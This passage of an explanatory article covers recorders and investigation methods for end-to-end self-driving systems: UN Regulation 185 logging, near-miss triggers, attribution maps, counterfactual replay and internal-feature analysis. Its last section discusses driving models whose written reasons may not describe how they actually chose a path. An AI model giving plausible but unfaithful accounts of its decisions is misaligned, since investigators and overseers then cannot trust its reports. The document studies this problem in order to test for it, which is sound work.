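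The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for the ADS in fully automated vehicles, also requires a log of events. China's mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497, took effect in January 2026. In the United States, engineers can use a voluntary standard, SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021). It defines a minimum set of data and a common format to supplement the EDR, because the ADS "could be the only witness" of a collision. Its stated purpose is to help reconstruct collisions, so it offers little to a motorcyclist whom the car narrowly missed.

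UN Regulation No. 185, which covers ADSs in general, would require a much fuller record. It applies to cars, vans, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The UN experts first wrote its recorder requirements as guidance, then moved them into an annex. According to the summary of that guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder must log events such as activation, departures from the conditions the system was designed for, and fallback responses to a failure or to the end of those conditions. Around a triggering event, it must also store time series (repeated readings of the same quantities), including vehicle dynamics and sensor information.

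These time series include the steering angle that the ADS requested, which an investigator can compare with how far the wheels turned. If the ADS requested 20 degrees and the wheels turned 26, the fault probably lies in the steering hardware or its electronics. If both figures are 20, the hardware carried out the request correctly, and the investigator has to examine the steps that led to the request.

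The record also includes the objects the system detected. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK on "detected objects" and the precision of the data. The experts approved definitions at the February meeting. Precision matters to the motorcyclist because a recorder that rounded distances to the nearest half metre would show a gap of 10 cm as zero and a gap of 30 cm as half a metre.

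An end-to-end model may never produce a list of objects to record. A maker could add a separate network that detects objects for the recorder, but what it detects might differ from what influenced the steering. Camera images are more useful here because they don't depend on how the model interprets the scene. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a correction proposed in April 2026 made images mandatory from 7 s before the trigger to 7 s after it. The last amendments before adoption also changed the data recording specifications (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026), so anyone relying on the exact interval should check it against the final annex.

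A car travelling at 25 m/s covers 175 m in seven seconds. The images might show the load falling off the truck and lying in plain view for two seconds before it appeared in the list of detected objects. A record that began at detection would not include that delay.

Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data may be stored on the vehicle or elsewhere, but people must be able to retrieve them through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. This makes the data readable but doesn't settle who has a legal right to read them. The car must also be able to display when the system was switched on or off, with some limits on access to the exact times to protect personal data.

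All of this applies only to automated driving. When delegates from the International Telecommunication Union and China asked about driver assistance at a UN session, the expert group's co-chair replied that the DSSAD was for automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car with hands-free assistance could make the same swerve but have no such recorder.

### The status of the new UN rules

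The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum adopted two because countries belong to different treaties. Members of a 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals under common UN Regulations such as No. 185. GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

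The forum has voted for No. 185, but the regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, which should be around the end of January 2027. It will not bind countries that have objected, and others can give notice that they won't apply it from that date.

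The GTR depends even more on national decisions. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement should start its own process to adopt all or part of a GTR, and that a member that decides it cannot do so tells the forum why. The forum's vote therefore does not by itself require car makers in the United States to fit the recorder.

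### Whether a near-miss triggers the recorder

In early 2026, UN experts were still discussing what should trigger recording. That January, CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, and OICA, which represents vehicle makers worldwide, submitted a paper on triggers for time-series recording in heavy vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the paper.

The guidance of March 2026 gives collisions as its example of a triggering event, and the summary of the June amendments does not mention near-misses, so it is unclear from either whether a near-miss would count. Unless the wording of the annex shows that it does, the motorcyclist cannot assume that No. 185 would preserve data from a swerve that ended without contact.

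One possible trigger is a short time to collision, which is the distance between two objects divided by the speed at which they are closing. When the car detected the load, this time was 38 / 25 = 1.5 s. For a rider travelling alongside at the same speed, the calculation has to use sideways distance. If he held his line and the car ended up 10 cm from him, then halfway through the swerve it was 0.85 m away and moving towards him at 2.7 m/s, which gives 0.3 s. The time fell to 0.2 s before the car straightened up. A trigger based only on objects ahead would still have preserved this event, because of the load, but it would have missed the arguably more alarming case of a car swerving towards the rider for no visible reason.

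A simple threshold would also trigger the recorder when nothing was wrong. A car creeping towards a garage wall at 1 m/s is one second from a collision when it is a metre away. Engineers would have to add conditions, such as a minimum speed or hard steering, and carmakers would want to know exactly which events count.

Still, there is a good argument for recording near-misses. The *Minimum Dataset Specification* from the UK's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) distinguishes lagging measures from leading ones, which collect data on a wider range of risky situations. It strongly recommends using both, because leading measures help reveal emerging risks and determine liability. If the car gave the motorcyclist only 10 cm because the network ignores riders, other cars with the same software will do it again. Recording the near-miss could reveal the fault before one of them hits somebody.

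### Should the record include the plan?

TRL was also commissioned by the UK Department for Transport to help specify and justify the data elements the DSSAD records, according to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. The UN expert group wants those data to help monitor how safely an ADS performs, so it matters whether they include the system's plan as well as what the system perceived and did.

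GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the UN guidance mentions vehicle dynamics and sensor information but no planned path. Without the planned path, a record of the fallen-load event would still include the detected objects, the requested steering and the car's motion, but not the step that connects them.

There are reasonable arguments for the omission. Driving systems plan in very different ways, so a standard format for plans would suit some of them badly. The 2016 PilotNet, for example, output steering commands directly and had no separate plan to record. A plan may also reveal more about a maker's design than a list of objects does. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, supported adopting the GTR but told NHTSA that parts of the draft could put confidential business information and individual privacy at risk. Finally, even if the record showed that the network planned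 to move 1.5 m, an investigator would still have to find out why.

Makers also object to the amount of data. GlobalAutoRegs reports that OICA raised concerns at a UN session about the volume that vehicles might have to transmit. With the eight cameras described above, 14 seconds of images come to 6.7 GB, or about 130 MB if compressed by a factor of 50. If a near-miss trigger fired once every 100 km, a car driven 15,000 km a year would produce 150 records, or about 20 GB. A memory card could hold that, so the objection is much less serious for storage in the car than for transmission. A million such cars would have to transmit 20 million GB a year, and someone would have to pay for it.

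The plan itself takes up little storage. A path in Alpamayo-R1 consists of 64 pairs of numbers, or 512 bytes at four bytes per number. If the system made ten plans a second, 14 seconds of plans would take up about 72 kB, roughly 0.05 per cent of the size of the compressed images. Recording every intermediate value inside the network would take far more space, because large networks produce enormous numbers of them.

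The strongest reason to record the plan is that perception and action can look right when the planning was wrong. The car that Kenny and colleagues tested stopped for a cyclist only because built-in rules overrode its planner. A record of only perception and action would show a cyclist and a car that stopped for him, which would give engineers no reason to suspect the planner.

Such a record could also hide a badly tuned controller. If the network planned a shift of 1.3 m and the controller turned it into one of 1.5 m, the record would show a request for 20 degrees and a wheel that turned 20 degrees, just as it would if the network had planned 1.5 m. The maker would need to correct the controller in the first case and perhaps retrain the network in the second.

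If the record omits the plan, the maker might recover it by running the model again. The public record would then depend on the maker's cooperation, and a model that samples its paths may produce a different plan the second time. Recording the chosen path, wherever the design produces one, would add very little data and would settle this kind of dispute. The case for also recording all the rejected paths is weaker, since they would add more data and expose more of the design.

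Whether the recorder should store the plan depends partly on the recorder's purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some experts at one session wanted the DSSAD to focus on system performance, while others also wanted it for reconstructing crashes and determining liability. An engineer needs the plan to check whether the ADS works properly, but someone who only has to decide whether the ADS or a human was driving does not.

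The list of data may grow. In January 2026, Japan proposed additional data elements for a second phase, and the European Commission made its own proposal a few days later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has also collected the views of governments and industry on end-to-end driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs's description of Japan's summary, they generally agreed that explainability and root-cause analysis (finding the condition whose correction would stop an event from recurring) are important. But they also thought that the framework of No. 185 generally suits end-to-end systems, and that these systems should not be a special case. Regulators could apply that view neutrally by requiring every system that produces a planned path to record it, whether it plans with a neural network or conventional software.

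### The maker's own logs

The maker's computers may still hold data that the official recorders leave out. *New developments on EDR (Event Data Recorder) for automated vehicles* (2020) concluded that the existing and planned EDR and DSSAD would probably not be enough to fully explain crashes involving automated and connected vehicles. It also reported that many manufacturers were recording their own accident data in non-standard forms. The draft of No. 185 came later and requires more than the recorders assessed in the paper, but the new rules still let makers keep any other data they find useful.

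Such a log could contain the full sensor data, the planned path, the random starting numbers and the exact software version. Makers need this material from difficult scenes to train and test the next version. A maker could, for example, program its cars to save the data whenever they steer hard near another vehicle. The car would then have a record of the swerve around the load even if the EDR and DSSAD had stored nothing.

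But the maker decides which events to save, how long to keep them and which software can open them. It might delete the recording after a month because nobody was hurt or complained. The motorcyclist would probably never know it had existed. If the file were missing, an outside investigator would find it hard to tell whether somebody had deleted it or the car had never saved it.

### What the record of the fallen load would contain

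Suppose the car has a recorder of the kind No. 185 describes, and a near-miss trigger fires when the car detects the load. The entries below are invented to match the earlier calculation, with a final gap of 10 cm to the motorcyclist.

| Time from trigger | Detected objects | Requested steering | Motion of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.0 s | Truck ahead | 0° | 25 m/s, centre of lane |
| 0.0 s | Load 38 m ahead; motorcycle 1.6 m to the left | 0° | 25 m/s, centre of lane |
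| 0.3 s | Load 30.5 m ahead; motorcycle 1.6 m to the left | 20° left | Beginning to move left |
| 0.85 s | Load 17 m ahead; motorcycle 0.85 m to the left | 20° right | 0.75 m left of centre |
| 1.4 s | Load 3 m ahead, to the right of the car's path; motorcycle 0.1 m to the left | 0° | 1.5 m left of centre |
| 7.0 s | Motorcycle behind | 0° | Centre of lane |

A real recorder would have many more rows, as well as the images and an entry showing that the ADS was engaged. This record would almost completely answer the question of what happened, one of the five about the swerve. The distances come from the car's own perception, so an investigator should check them against the images, especially when the gap is only 10 cm.

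It would partly show what the system computed. The table shows that the ADS detected both the load and the motorcycle and requested 20 degrees. It doesn't show the planned path, and detecting the motorcycle doesn't prove that the planner took it into account.

The record also doesn't show which feature of the scene determined how far the car moved. One network might have moved the car 1.5 m because that was just enough to clear the load and left the rider all the remaining room. Another might have moved it 1.5 m because drivers in its training data usually moved that far, with the rider having no effect on its output. Both would produce the same table. The record also contains nothing about the training that made the network tend to move the car that far.

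The record would provide some of the facts needed to judge whether the turn was justified, but not the standard for judging it. It would show how close the car came to the motorcyclist and, if the images are clear enough, how much room remained beside the load. If the car cleared the load by 60 cm and the motorcyclist by 10 cm, he would have a strong reason to ask why the car had not divided the space more evenly. Engineers would have to run the same model on the recorded scene with the motorcycle removed to find out whether his presence had affected the steering at all.

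## Testing which part of the scene changed the steering

Engineers who have the recorded scene and the network that drove the car can test what the steering depended on. They can calculate how sensitive the steering was to each part of the camera image and show the result as an attribution map. They can also change the scene and run the network again. Attribution maps are the older method and need less data, but rerunning the network on a changed scene comes much closer to answering the motorcyclist's question.

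### How an attribution map works

A camera image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The simplest attribution map shows how much the steering angle would change if one pixel became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. This rate of change is the gradient:

gradient at a pixel = change in steering angle / small change in that pixel's brightness

An engineer can calculate it for every pixel at once:

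1. Run the network on the image and keep the values that each layer produces on the way to the steering angle.
2. Work backwards from the angle. Find how strongly it depends on each value in the last layer, then how strongly those values depend on the layer before, and combine the rates layer by layer until you reach the pixels.
3. Ignore the plus and minus signs, and colour each pixel according to the size of its gradient.

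Training relies on the same backward calculation to find how the steering error depends on each weight.

Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the gradient at one pixel on the edge of the fallen load is 0.002 degrees per brightness level. Making that pixel ten levels brighter would turn the wheel about 0.02 degrees further. No single pixel matters much, but thousands of sensitive pixels close together form a visible patch. If the network outputs a path instead of an angle, the engineer first has to choose one number to explain, such as the sideways shift after 1.1 seconds.

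### Early tests on driving networks

In their 2017 PilotNet paper, Bojarski and colleagues made a map without using gradients. They averaged the output values within each image-processing layer, enlarged the average from the top layer to the size of the layer below, multiplied the two together, and repeated this down to the original image. A region stands out on this map if every image-processing layer responded to it. That doesn't prove the region affected the steering, because the later layers, which compute the steering, might give it almost no weight.

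To test the map, the researchers took the regions it marked most strongly, added a 30-pixel margin, and shifted them sideways while keeping the rest of the image still. Then they shifted the background and kept the marked regions still. Across 200 images, shifting the marked regions changed the steering in proportion to the distance shifted, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

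This is good evidence that the map identified what mattered for keeping in lane. But the test moved lane lines, parked cars and road edges as one group, so it could not show which of them mattered. The wide margin also made the test easier to pass. The researchers reported the median change, which may differ from the change in any single image, so explaining one swerve requires the result for that swerve.

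The same year, Kim and Canny, two Berkeley researchers, tested regions of the image one at a time. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, they built a network that divided each image into 200 cells and gave each cell an attention weight, which controlled how much information from that cell reached the part of the network that computed the steering. They used about 16 hours of driving video from three data sets, and the attention weights did not make the steering noticeably less accurate. On video from the company Comma.ai, the average error was 2.44 degrees with the best attention setting and 2.54 degrees for a network like PilotNet.

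Kim and Canny then grouped the high-attention areas into separate regions, blacked out each region in turn, and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. If it didn't, they classed the region as spurious. They found that 62 per cent of the regions were spurious on the Comma.ai video and 58 per cent on video from a Hyundai research centre. They explain some of these by saying that the network has to process any place where a road sign might be, even if only a bush is there.

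The exact percentages depend on the method. Ordinary driving video contains no black patches, so the network may react to the patch itself, making the covered region seem more important than it is. Conversely, blacking out one lane line may have no effect while the other is visible, even if the network relies on both.

### What a map leaves out

An attribution map can show that the steering was sensitive to the part of the image that contains the load, but not why the wheel turned 20 degrees. The patch over the load might look the same whether the network responded to the load's width, colour or distance. PilotNet's map was also rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so its values weren't in degrees.

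Gradients do have the right units, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes. A network might, for example, shift the car 1.5 m whenever the evidence for an obstacle passes a certain level. A large load in good light puts the evidence far above that level, so making its pixels slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the steering. The gradient is zero and the map is blank over the load, although removing the load would cancel the whole shift.

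Some maps barely depend on the trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal. Plain gradient maps did, but a popular variant called guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map even after the researchers had randomized the upper layers. Much of what it showed was edges, which a simple edge detector can find with no training. The researchers didn't test driving networks, but engineers could easily run the same check on one before showing anyone its maps.

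Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found that the structure of one recent driving network tended to produce high values in the centre of the map, which could hide the real signal. They also point out that a network may respond to lighting, the overall layout of a scene or the car's own speed, none of which corresponds to a particular part of the image. If the car's speed affected how far it swerved around the load, the map could not show that.

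### Counterfactual replay

In a counterfactual replay, engineers run the recorded event through the same model again with one thing changed. This resembles the but-for test in law, in which a court asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. The results below are invented for the fallen-load example.

| Change to the recorded scene | Angle at the steering wheel | What it suggests |
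|---|---|---|
| None | 20° left | The replay reproduces the event |
| Load removed | 0° | Without the load, the car would have gone straight |
| Motorcyclist removed | 20° left | The motorcyclist did not affect the turn |
| Motorcyclist moved 20 cm closer | 20° left | The car would have hit him |
| Load replaced by a flat sheet of cardboard | 20° left | The car swerves just as far for something it could safely drive over |

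The load caused the turn, and the motorcyclist had no effect on it. The car missed him by 10 cm because of where he happened to be riding. As the fourth row shows, if he had been 20 cm closer and the car had followed the same path, it would have hit him.

These results, like those of any counterfactual test, apply only to the scene tested. Engineers would have to repeat the test with riders in many positions before they could say that riders never affect the network's steering.

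In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on six publicly released driving models. They took 246 recorded scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path, erased the pedestrian from the image, filled in the background, and ran each model on both versions. Because the recorded car was standing still in most of the scenes, they also ran each scene with the speed input set to 4 and to 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the path a model planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went.

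A model that takes pedestrians into account should plan a different path in those cases once the pedestrian is back in the image. The researchers counted a response as genuine avoidance if the path moved and the clearance grew, each by an average of at least half a metre. Only 15 of the 787 cases, or 1.9 per cent, qualified. One model, DiffusionDrive, rarely hit anyone in these tests, but mainly because it planned to drive only about half as far as a human driver would, so its collision record is little evidence of how it responds to pedestrians.

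The 1.9 per cent is not a failure rate for cars on the road. The tests used research models, one of which learned to drive only in simulation. Each test covered a single plan of 2.5 seconds, whereas a real car plans again many times a second and might respond later. Setting the speed to 8 m/s when the images came from a stationary car may also have given some models contradictory inputs. But the speed setting doesn't explain everything, because only one case in 53 counted as avoidance at the recorded speeds.

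### What a replay needs

A replay is only as good as the match between its inputs and what the model received on the road. Engineers need:

- **The raw sensor data.** Compressed images can lose detail that the network used. Many models also take in several earlier frames and the car's recent motion, so a single image is not enough.
- **The exact version of the model.** An update a week after the near-miss could change the weights, and the new model might swerve differently or not at all.
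- **The calibration.** This records where each camera or other sensor sat on the car and which way it pointed. An error of one degree would misplace the load by 38 × tan 1° = 0.66 m. In the earlier example, moving the load only half a metre cut the angle from 20 degrees to 13.
- **The timing.** At 25 m/s the car covers 2.5 m in a tenth of a second, so engineers must give the model each frame at the moment it originally arrived.
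- **The random seed.** This number fixes the starting noise of a model that samples its paths, so engineers need it to reproduce the original plan.

The images and object lists that a DSSAD keeps would help to reconstruct the scene, but most of the items listed above probably exist only in the maker's logs, if anywhere.

Engineers should replay the unchanged scene before editing it. If the log records a steering angle of 20 degrees and the replay produces 14, something in the inputs or the software differs from what the car used, and results from edited scenes would prove little about the event.

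### When an edit changes too much or too little

Removing a load from a video requires removing its shadow and filling in the road behind it. If the edit leaves a smudge, the network may swerve around it. Yang, Huang and colleagues checked their edits with a separate object detector, which still found the pedestrian in 8.5 per cent of the edited images. They also pasted patches of filled-in background onto empty road, and these shifted the plans by 5 to 17 per cent as much as removing a pedestrian did. An investigator could run the same control by pasting a patch beside the load and checking that the steering angle stays at 20 degrees.

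Image generators can make larger errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) used one to add and remove pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights in recorded scenes, or change the colour of the lights. In one failed edit, the generator put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. If the driving model had then braked less, nobody could have told which of these changes was responsible.

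An edit must also be consistent across sensors. If engineers erase the load from the front camera but leave it in the lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light), the network gets conflicting evidence about whether there is an obstacle. Yang, Huang and colleagues deleted the matching lidar points for the one model that used them. For models with several cameras, they kept only scenes in which the pedestrian appeared in the front view alone. *SceneCrafter* (2025) takes a more general approach, using a learned editor that can remove or insert objects across several camera views and change the weather or time of day. *DrivingGaussian++* (2025) builds a three-dimensional reconstruction of the recorded scene and edits that, so one change can carry over to every view.

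### When the replayed world drifts from the real one

Even a perfect edit works only for a short time, because the recorded images follow the real car's path. Suppose engineers remove the load and the simulated car goes straight. In the recording, the real car was 0.75 m left of the lane centre 0.85 seconds after it detected the load. If the engineers keep feeding in the recorded images, the network receives the view from a swerve the simulated car never made. It might then steer right to correct the swerve, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that removing the load makes the car turn right.

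The simplest way to test what changed the initial turn is to replay only the moment of decision, before the two versions separate. To find out whether a gentler swerve would have ended safely, engineers need a simulator that redraws the scene from the car's new position and lets the other road users respond. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) passes a written instruction, such as inserting a taxi six metres ahead, to a trained traffic model that generates new paths for the road users. *TerrainForge* (2026) changes the road in reconstructed recordings, and its experiments with several vehicles showed that letting the surrounding traffic respond can change the estimated interaction with the vehicle in front.

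These simulators can make a longer replay more realistic, but nobody can check the motorcyclist's simulated reaction against what he would have done. A finding that the load caused the initial turn is therefore much firmer than a claim that a 15-degree turn would have led to a safe outcome two seconds later.

### When either of two things was enough

The but-for test can give the wrong answer if a scene contains two sufficient causes. Suppose a plank lies next to the load, and either alone would have made the car swerve 20 degrees. If engineers replay the scene with only one of them removed, the car still swerves because of the other. The two replays therefore suggest that neither object mattered. The steering angle drops to zero only when engineers remove both.

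Engineers can guard against this by removing objects in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten objects, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the scene. In practice they would start with the objects near the car's path and test pairs.

The same problem can arise inside the system when two inputs carry the same information. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a model in the simulator CARLA and set its inputs to zero one at a time. The model drove much worse without the overhead view it built from its cameras and lidar, but its driving barely changed without the separate list of obstacles. They concluded that the list was insignificant. But the overhead view probably showed the obstacles too, so even if the list was insignificant, the obstacles may not have been.

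### When the model samples its paths

If a model starts from random numbers, one run with the motorcyclist and one without can differ by chance. Suppose the steering angle varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 degrees, so a gap of two degrees could easily arise by chance. With fifty runs of each version, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages falls to 1.5 × √(2/50) = 0.3 degrees, and an effect of one degree would be more than three times that uncertainty.

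Engineers can also give both versions the same random start, as Yang, Huang and colleagues did with DiffusionDrive. This removes much of the noise, and if engineers use the original seed, they test the plan the car actually made. This test doesn't show what the model usually does, so a thorough investigation would include both kinds of test.

The average can hide runs in which the car would have hit the motorcyclist. If the car shifts by 1.4 m in 47 runs and by 1.8 m in the other three, the average is about 1.42 m, but the car would have hit him in those three. Investigators should therefore report the whole range of results. Even fifty runs without a collision don't rule one out, because a model that hits him in 5 per cent of runs would still miss him in all fifty about 8 per cent of the time.

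### Relying on the wrong cue

A replay sometimes shows that the steering depended on something other than the obvious cause. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a network that learns to brake by copying human drivers. Its camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver presses the brake. In the training data the light almost perfectly predicts braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. But on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The same network trained with the dashboard covered would do better, because it would have to learn from the road.

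They called this causal confusion, meaning that a model relies on something that accompanies the right cue instead of the cue itself. Ordinary test scores may not reveal it, because if the test recordings also come from human drivers, the dashboard light is as reliable a cue there as it was in training. The proposed remedy, as Li and colleagues describe it, is to train one network that can follow many assumptions about which inputs matter, then use targeted tests to find the assumption that produces good driving.

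The car's own recent motion can mislead a network in a similar way. A driver who was turning a tenth of a second ago is usually still turning, so a network can score well by continuing what the car was already doing. Researchers call this the copycat problem. Copying recent motion would be dangerous with the fallen load, because the car was going straight until it had to turn.

In the fallen-load case, the network may have learned to swerve when the truck ahead brakes hard, because loads on the road and brake lights often appeared together in its training data. To test this, engineers could remove the load from the scene but leave the brake lights on. If the car still turns 20 degrees, the load did not trigger the swerve, and the car might not swerve for a load that fell when no truck was in view. Knowing this would be more useful for preventing another crash than knowing more about the size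 of the turn.

Current models do respond to irrelevant cues. When Yang, Huang and colleagues removed a pedestrian from the images, every model's plan moved only 23 to 47 per cent as far as it did when they darkened the images to resemble night. The researchers treat lighting as irrelevant, which is debatable, since careful people often drive more slowly in the dark. But three of the six models planned to drive faster in the darkened scenes, one of them by 37 per cent, which is not a sensible response to darkness.

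Part of the problem may start with the image encoder, the part of a model that turns images into numbers. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four encoders, using 400 pairs of original and edited images for each type of edit. The output of the three general-purpose encoders changed more when the scene turned to night or rain than when a vehicle ahead disappeared or a pedestrian appeared. For one of these, the widely used DINOv2, the object edits had 43 per cent as much effect as the changes of light and weather. For the fourth, which the researchers had trained for driving themselves, the object edits had 41 per cent more effect than the changes of light and weather. The researchers measured the encoding, not the steering. A planner can learn to disregard a change in lighting, but responding to a pedestrian is harder if the pedestrian barely alters the planner's input.

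### Reading the network's internal features

Replay treats the network as a sealed box, but researchers have begun to open it. At each layer a driving network represents the scene as a list of a few hundred numbers. One number may respond to several unrelated things, such as wet roads and parked vans, so reading them individually is seldom useful. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of features:

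list of numbers ≈ strength of feature 1 × pattern 1 + strength of feature 2 × pattern 2 + …

Training forces most of the strengths to be zero in any one scene, and the remaining features are often easier to interpret. Researchers find the scenes in which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "car ahead". Then they can strengthen the feature or switch it off, run the rest of the driving network, and see what happens to the path.

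Motzkus and Bernhard applied this method to a driving model called GTRS, which scores many possible paths on properties such as progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights. Features for a car ahead influenced all the scores, including the one for traffic lights. They suggest that the model had learned a correlation, because a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. This looks like causal confusion in a current model, although the finding concerns one of its scores and does not show that the model ran any red lights.

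They also switched off three features that seemed harmful. The model's overall driving score on a standard benchmark rose from 0.496 to 0.593, but the original model had scored 0.524 before they inserted the autoencoder, so the real gain was smaller. The altered model left the road less often and had fewer collisions, but made less progress. This is strong evidence that the features affected the driving, but weaker evidence that anyone understands them, because the researchers chose them for their influence on the scores rather than for what they represented.

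Gagvani and colleagues studied a simpler planner with one front camera, combining replay with an analysis of the planner's internal features. They made 615 edited images, ran the planner on them with the car's past motion and route unchanged, and recorded which features responded. In one example, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to stopping. They also strengthened individual features and measured the effect on braking. If a feature responds to red lights and the planner uses it to stop, the two measurements should agree. They agreed in direction 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing, and the correlation was only 0.17. Many features that responded to a hazard therefore had little to do with how the planner braked for it.

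Some features did have a consistent effect on the path. Strengthening the best one for sideways movement shifted the end of the planned path in the same direction in about 95 per cent of the 64 scenes tested. But the researchers picked this feature from several hundred candidates, and its average effect was less than half the normal variation between scenes. They didn't test any of this in a car, or in a simulator where the plan changes what happens next.

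For the fallen load, replay shows that removing the motorcyclist doesn't change the turn, but not whether the network failed to represent him or represented him and gave him no weight. Internal features could help engineers tell which. If they found a feature for "motorcycle alongside" that was strong during the event, and strengthening it further didn't change the path, the planning would need fixing. If they found no such feature, the network might never have registered him, or the autoencoder might have missed the feature. They could then add motorcyclists to other scenes and check whether anything inside the network changed.

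## Driving models that state their own reasons

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and produces a planned path and a short text giving reasons for it. Anyone can read the text in seconds, whereas finding a feature for "motorcycle alongside" inside a network takes a research team. If such a model had driven the car in the example, its log might contain the sentence "Steer left to avoid the fallen load, leaving room for the motorcyclist." That sentence would be valuable evidence if it gave the actual reasons for the turn, but a plausible sentence that didn't would be misleading.

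BDD-X, a data set from 2018, contained people's written explanations of drivers' behaviour. In 2024 the British company Wayve presented LINGO-2, a model that could produce both a commentary and a path for the car to follow.

### How Alpamayo produces a sentence and a path

Much of the research on stated reasons uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, because the company publishes their weights and other researchers can run them. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists three: Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA first called Alpamayo-R1; Alpamayo 1.5; and Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August 2026. The first two have 10 billion weights each and the newest has 34 billion. All three work in the same way:

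1. Encoders turn the camera images, the car's recent motion and any text instruction into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A language model from NVIDIA's Cosmos family generates the reasons, one word or part of a word at a time. Each word depends on the scene and on the words before it.
3. The decoder turns random numbers into a path, as described earlier, using what the language model has computed from the scene and the reasons.

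A sample sentence in NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation of why* (2026) begins "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones". In symbols, the process is

P(reasons, path | scene) = P(reasons | scene) × P(path | reasons, scene)

where P is a probability and the bar means "given". The scene appears in the last term as well as the reasons, so the decoder can work out a path from the images whatever the sentence says.

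The decoder needs the images because the sentence is too vague to steer by. "Steer left to avoid the fallen load" could mean a shift of 0.75 m or 1.5 m.

NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as cloud-based teachers that developers can use to train smaller models for the car, although it has also road-tested Alpamayo-R1 in a vehicle. A smaller model that learned only the teacher's paths would give no reasons, and one that also learned its reasons would need its own tests, because the connection between its text and its path might differ from the teacher's.

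### Where the reasons come from

Drivers don't write down their reasons as they drive, so somebody has to supply them afterwards. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier collections of such reasons for vague advice to be cautious and for irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Some reasons also mention events the driver could not yet have seen, because the labeller had watched the whole clip. NVIDIA's alternative, the "chain of causation", links each reason to a specific driving decision and to evidence visible before that decision.

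NVIDIA now offers a tool that writes these labels without human help. It works out the manoeuvre from the recorded path, picks the key moment, and has a vision-language model write the cause. NVIDIA combined automatic labelling with human checks for its own training data. It used about 3 million labels for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, and 3.7 million for Alpamayo 2 Super.

The labels are therefore post-hoc explanations themselves. If a driver moved left because a van was drifting towards her, and there were cones on the right, the label might mention the cones instead. A model that imitates such labels learns to write what a well-informed observer would say about a manoeuvre. Its sentences are plausible, but they may not describe how the model chose its own path.

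NVIDIA tries to close this gap with reinforcement learning. The reward scores the path, the quality of the reasons as judged by another large model, and whether the reasons agree with the path. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, reconstructed the agreement check from NVIDIA's description. Their version translates the text and the path separately into simple labels, such as "accelerate" or "steer left", and compares them. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, point out that NVIDIA needed the check because, in NVIDIA's own tests, rewarding only the quality of the reasons made the paths less accurate.

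*Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of the model's reasons by 45 per cent and their agreement with its planned path by 37 per cent. On difficult cases, the full model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. NVIDIA's model list cites the same paper for a 35 per cent cut in close encounters, perhaps from a different version. These results, which NVIDIA measured on its own model, suggest that training a model to give reasons can improve its driving, but better driving doesn't prove that the reasons are true.

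NVIDIA goes further and claims that the text makes driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". An auditor could inspect the sentence about the fallen load, but would learn little about the steering from it if the sentence did not affect the path.

### Does the path follow the words?

Researchers can test this by changing the stated reasons, keeping the images the same, and measuring how far the path moves. The usual measure is the average displacement between the old path and the new one:

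average displacement = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

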